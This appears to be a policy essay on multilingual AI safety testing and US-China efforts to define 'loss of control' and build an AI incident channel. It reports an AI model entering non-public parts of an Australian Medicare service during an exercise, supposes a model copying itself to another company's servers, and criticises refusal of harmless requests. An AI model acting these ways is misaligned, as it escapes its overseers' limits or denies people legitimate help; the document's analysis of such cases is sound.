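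The study also shows why a high refusal rate is a poor target. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful requests as harmless or mostly harmless. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A model that refuses this request in Thai but answers it in English gets a better safety score in Thai, even though the refusal is less useful to the Thai speaker and no safer.

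### Who designs the tests?

The institutes' joint test of two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, had similar results on a smaller scale. On average, annotators accepted 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's, and most other languages scored slightly lower than English. But on questions about privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The published figures come from a single run in each language, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

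The institutes belong to a network of ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives its current name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute has also dropped "safety" from its name. The network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026.

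A later joint test, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covered AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. This time the institutes used two graders instead of one, and translated the grading instructions into the language of each task to see whether that changed the graders' reasoning. They still started with English tasks and translated them into eight other languages.

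The *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, refers to emerging evidence that models' safety training can be less effective outside English. Users usually reach a model through a product, which may add filters and hidden instructions. These could make up for the weakness or introduce new errors. Developers should therefore test the model and the product separately in each language so that they know which one to fix.

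It also matters who decides what a test measures. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish contributing tasks, data or languages from setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. They found that in all three of the network's published joint tests, the institutes that led the test also ran the models. In the test of agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and annotated material in Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running a model.

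This division of work is efficient and keeps the scores comparable, but a Kenyan expert can correct the Kiswahili word for "fraud" without being able to change what the test treats as fraud. Adan and colleagues also looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that when local researchers designed the work but did not control the computers, funding or access to models, they never had more than partial independence. A team in Nairobi that could set its own criteria and run the models itself might find failures that a translated test would miss.

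## How can states and scientists agree when their words differ?

A researcher can usually rewrite a badly translated test question the same day they find it, but a negotiator who finds an ambiguous word in an international agreement has to persuade another government to change it. Sometimes the negotiator has good reason to leave the word alone. That depends largely on whether the agreement only expresses a shared view or requires somebody to act.

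### When two readings do no harm

The United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979 with a joint communiqué in English and Chinese. In the English text, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认), which can also mean "recognise" and so suggests that the United States accepts the position. American officials said they relied on the English. The two governments have kept diplomatic relations ever since without settling on one reading.

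The ambiguity helped because the sentence didn't require either government to act by a particular date. Each government could quote its own version to its own public, and they might not have issued a communiqué if the sentence had been clearer.

A more recent phrase, "relationship of strategic stability", works similarly. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of President Xi's visit to Washington that September, starting with an agreement to build such a relationship. The American experts' glossary at Brookings defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force. The leaders seem to mean something much broader, since they base the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". An arms-control specialist and a trade official can both support the agreement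 and mean different things by it, because nobody has to certify that the relationship is stable.

Vague agreement can also lead to more precise agreement. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wants to build on the 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons by adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. But if the details never follow, governments can interpret the vague version to suit themselves. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, report that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because, without one, China and the US could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy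 in their weapons.

Scientists can tolerate rival definitions for longer than governments can. A researcher can define "loss of control" at the start of a paper, and a reader who dislikes the definition can still check the results. Scientists need a common definition once they pool their data, for example to find out whether incidents are becoming more frequent in two countries.

### A duty to report "loss of control"

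Suppose two governments sign an agreement with this clause: "Each party shall notify the other within 24 hours of any loss of control of an advanced AI system."

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the clause had been in force, a Chinese lawyer who followed Li Qiang's glossary entry would have expected a report, because the model was not doing what OpenAI intended. An American lawyer who followed the American experts' definition might have seen no duty to report if OpenAI's staff could still direct and oversee the model. In that case, the Chinese government would have learned of the incident from the press and concluded that the Americans had broken the agreement,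 while the Americans believed they had kept it.

Officials could also report too much. If Chinese officials reported every trivial fault that Li's definition covers, their American counterparts might receive dozens of reports a week. The Americans would probably start reading them less carefully and might miss a serious one.

Wording matters even more for a duty to stop. If developers had to halt training after any loss of control, a company under the broad definition might have to stop over a minor malfunction, while one under the narrow definition could continue as long as people could still oversee the model. Because halting is expensive, each government would have reason to suspect that the other had chosen its definition for convenience.

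The negotiators could avoid the phrase altogether. Their clause might instead require notice within 24 hours if an AI system:

- keeps running for more than ten minutes after an authorised person orders it to stop, or
- gains access to a computer that its operator has no permission to use.

The Australian incident meets the second condition, whatever either lawyer means by "control". The new clause still contains words that need translating, such as "authorised" and "permission", but lawyers in both countries use these ideas every day. The clause also leaves out some cases that Li's definition covers, such as a program that works as instructed but whose decisions nobody can understand. A Chinese negotiator who wanted reports of such cases would have to ask for a third condition, and the Americans would have to accept or refuse it. Both sides would then know about their disagreement before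 an incident happened.

### Why there are two glossaries

The two glossaries came out of unofficial diplomatic talks, known as Track II dialogue, that Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have organised since October 2019, usually in neutral countries. Participants found early on that they could not understand each other's views precisely without knowing how the other side defined its terms (Brookings, 2025).

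They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", in Munich on 18 February 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they chose to compare definitions that their governments' agencies had already published rather than look for "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". The American glossary followed on 30 August 2024, with nine more terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

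This method let the experts publish entries while relations between their governments were poor, because nobody had to give up a definition. A single definition of "loss of control" would probably have left out either weapons knowledge, which matters to Li, or deception, which matters to the Americans. With two entries, a reader can see both concerns. Dong Ting, who took part in the talks, told China Daily that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently", and so to find out where the two sides perceive risk differently.

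But the glossaries don't establish which definition applies when both governments sign the same document. They also contain no worked examples, so they don't show how the experts would classify a real incident. The American experts note that official policy overrides their definitions, so an American diplomat could disregard any of them.

Published accounts also misdescribe the glossaries. China Daily's article calls them a single "shared glossary". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) correctly says the two sides had not agreed on a joint glossary, but it also claims that the Americans' terminology lacks "meaningful human control", which has an entry in the American glossary. Putting each pair of definitions side by side on one bilingual page would make such mistakes less likely.

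### The official dialogue in 2026

The two governments began their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then did not formally discuss its risks again for two years. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected it to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States.

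At that round, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. Days later, during Xi's visit, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for incidents. Each published its own version of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them both:

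| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government did not adopt the term. The following Monday, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports.

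AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses humans at almost everything. Under that definition, a chatbot's break-in to a power station's computers would be an "SI incident" only if the chatbot were superintelligent. The White House clearly means AI in general, so the name does no harm for now, but it could cause trouble if a later agreement used "SI" to define what governments must report.

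Neither version defines an incident, and both omit the link to national security that was in Bessent's proposal. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what either side should do after an alert. They had not announced a date for the November exchange either.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails, the channel or a new round of the dialogue. It quotes only general remarks by Xi about guarding against AI's "safety risks" and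 keeping AI under human control. It is therefore unclear whether the November exchange took place. The dialogue has been held at least once and the channel has political approval, but neither government has publicly defined what would make it use the channel.

### Other ways to fix a meaning

Governments have several alternatives to parallel glossaries. Each settles a different part of the problem:

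| Method | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel glossaries | What each side's experts mean | Which meaning applies in a joint document |
| One negotiated glossary | A common definition of each term | Terms they cannot agree on, and how to apply the rest |
| Equally authentic treaty texts | That no language outranks another | The meaning in a disputed case, until somebody decides it |
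| EU language versions | The same, with a court to decide | The meaning until the court rules |
| A threshold or test | Which cases count | Whether those are the cases that matter |

States can negotiate a single glossary. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, after several years of work led by China. It gives agreed definitions of more than 200 terms and their equivalents in the five countries' languages. Rival nuclear powers can therefore agree on definitions if they have time and choose suitable terms.

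Agreement is easier when a term is defined by a physical measurement. Highly enriched uranium, for example, is uranium that contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, which laboratories in any country can measure. Terms from military strategy are harder to agree on. The usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", *weishe* (威慑), can also cover forcing an opponent to do something, and an agreed definition won't stop officials from using the word in that sense elsewhere. "Alignment" and "control" are more like "deterrence" in this respect.

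The parties to a joint glossary must also decide who writes the first draft. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, warns in the same newsletter that China would not accept risk assessments or other frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Beijing may have accepted the nuclear glossary more readily because China had a leading role in it.

Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when a treaty has official texts in several languages, each text has equal authority unless the parties agree that one of them prevails. Lawyers presume that a term has the same meaning in every text. If the ordinary rules of interpretation do not resolve a difference in meaning, they must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

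The International Court of Justice applied this rule in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom Arizona had sentenced to death. On 3 March 1999, the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent Walter's execution while Germany's case was pending. Arizona executed him that day. The United States argued that such orders were not binding, because the English text of the court's Statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken". The French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken".

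In 2001, two years after LaGrand was executed, the judges ruled that the orders are binding. They reasoned that the Statute is meant to let the court settle disputes, and that the court could not do so if a country were free to destroy the rights at issue before the judgment. This reading reconciled the two texts.

A dispute over AI could easily move faster than that. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but the judges held that this rule of Article 33 also binds countries as customary law. The larger problem is that neither the United States nor China accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, so there might be no judge to reconcile an English "loss of control" with a Chinese *shikong*. The two governments could agree that one text prevails, as China has done with the English text in many investment treaties. That would settle which text governs, but an English definition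 can be ambiguous too.

The European Union's AI Act has 24 equally authoritative language versions, and national courts can ask the EU's Court of Justice what it means. Article 14 requires "human oversight" of high-risk AI systems. The German version uses *menschliche Aufsicht*, a close equivalent, but the French uses *contrôle humain*. *Contrôle* often means checking, as in a passport check, but can also mean control in the English sense. A French company might therefore think it needs more power over its system than an English reader would expect, or that an occasional inspection is enough.

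The rest of the article makes both mistakes less likely by listing what the person in charge must be able to do: understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Because of this list, it matters much less whether a reader starts from "oversight" or *contrôle*.

The Act also defines a "serious incident" by its results, which include a death, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These are easier to recognise than a loss of control. But the definition may not cover a near miss, such as when engineers catch a model copying itself to another company's servers and delete the copies before they do any damage. Another government would probably want to know about such a case.

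**Thresholds and tests.** Numerical thresholds hardly need translating. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is capable enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules for such models if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold means the same in Greek and Finnish, although lawyers still have to decide which computations count as training. But it measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, a dangerous one could fall below the threshold.

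A short list of questions can work where no single number will. Under the International Health Regulations, governments assess an outbreak by asking whether:

- its impact on public health is serious
- it is unusual or unexpected
- there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries
- there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

The International Health Regulations require governments to answer four questions about a public health event, including whether its impact is serious and whether it could spread to other countries. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Officials can disagree about what counts as "serious", but they have to answer specific questions instead of debating what an emergency is. Negotiators could write similar questions for AI, starting with whether the system ignored an order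 to stop.

They could also take some wording from the American glossary. Its entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" covers technical failures that set off a chain reaction governments cannot quickly stop, and crises in which governments cannot tell whether the other side is escalating on purpose. This fits the purpose of a warning channel better than "loss of control" does, though the entry applies only to military systems.

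### Are words really the obstacle?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the main problem is that the United States and China compete for military and economic power and don't trust each other. According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Euronews headlined its report on the meeting *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders disagreed even though each understood what the other meant.

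Better definitions would not have helped the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, because the two sides came to discuss different subjects. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts and leave export controls off the agenda.

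Hotlines can also fail when the message is clear. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to respond until the top leadership has decided what to say, which may take days. Even if the drafters had defined "incident" well, an official who had to wait three days for permission could not comply with a clause requiring notice within 24 hours.

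Interests and distrust therefore explain better than language does why the two countries have no agreement to slow AI development. The incident channel is different, because both governments have already said they want it. Bessent said in November that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)), but he presented avoiding misunderstandings as a shared interest. Part of the remaining work on the channel is agreeing on definitions. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that without common criteria for giving notice, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

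Distrust also makes wording more important. A rival who receives a confusing alert may assume the worst, whereas an ally will probably call to ask what it means. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a Cold War model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The following year, the two countries promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. They did not have to trust each other to understand such a message. AI incidents are harder to report because they are unscheduled and may be difficult to recognise, so negotiators would need to agree in advance on what an alert should contain.

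### How to tell a misunderstanding from a disagreement

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, has suggested that the two countries hold talks on terminology and joint or parallel exercises based on imaginary AI incidents. Combining them would help show how much of the problem is due to words.

Organisers could give American and Chinese experts the same 20 incidents and ask which ones a government should have to report as a loss of control. In an invented example, the Americans use their own glossary and choose 6, while the Chinese use theirs and choose 14. The groups then swap glossaries and judge a similar set of incidents. If the Americans now choose 13 and the Chinese 7, most of the gap came from the definitions, and better drafting could close it. If the Americans choose 7 and the Chinese 13, most of the gap came from different views about what is worth reporting, which the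 two groups would have to negotiate.

Each group should also predict the other's answers. If the Americans expect the Chinese to report 7 incidents and the Chinese report 14, the Americans have misunderstood them. If the Americans correctly predict 14 but think that is far too many, they understand the Chinese position and disagree with it.

Neither result would show whether experts were interpreting the definitions in their own country's favour. To test this, the organisers could give everyone the same incident, but tell half of each group that it involved an American company's model and the other half that it involved a Chinese company's. If American experts are more likely to say the incident should be reported when the model is Chinese, and Chinese experts do the reverse, national interest is affecting their judgements and a clearer definition will only partly solve the problem.

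Officials may behave differently from experts in an exercise, so how they act in real negotiations matters too. A government that leaves "incident" undefined may not have worked on a definition yet. But if the other side offers a clear definition in both languages, and the government understands it, rejects it and proposes no alternative, it probably wants to remain free not to report incidents.
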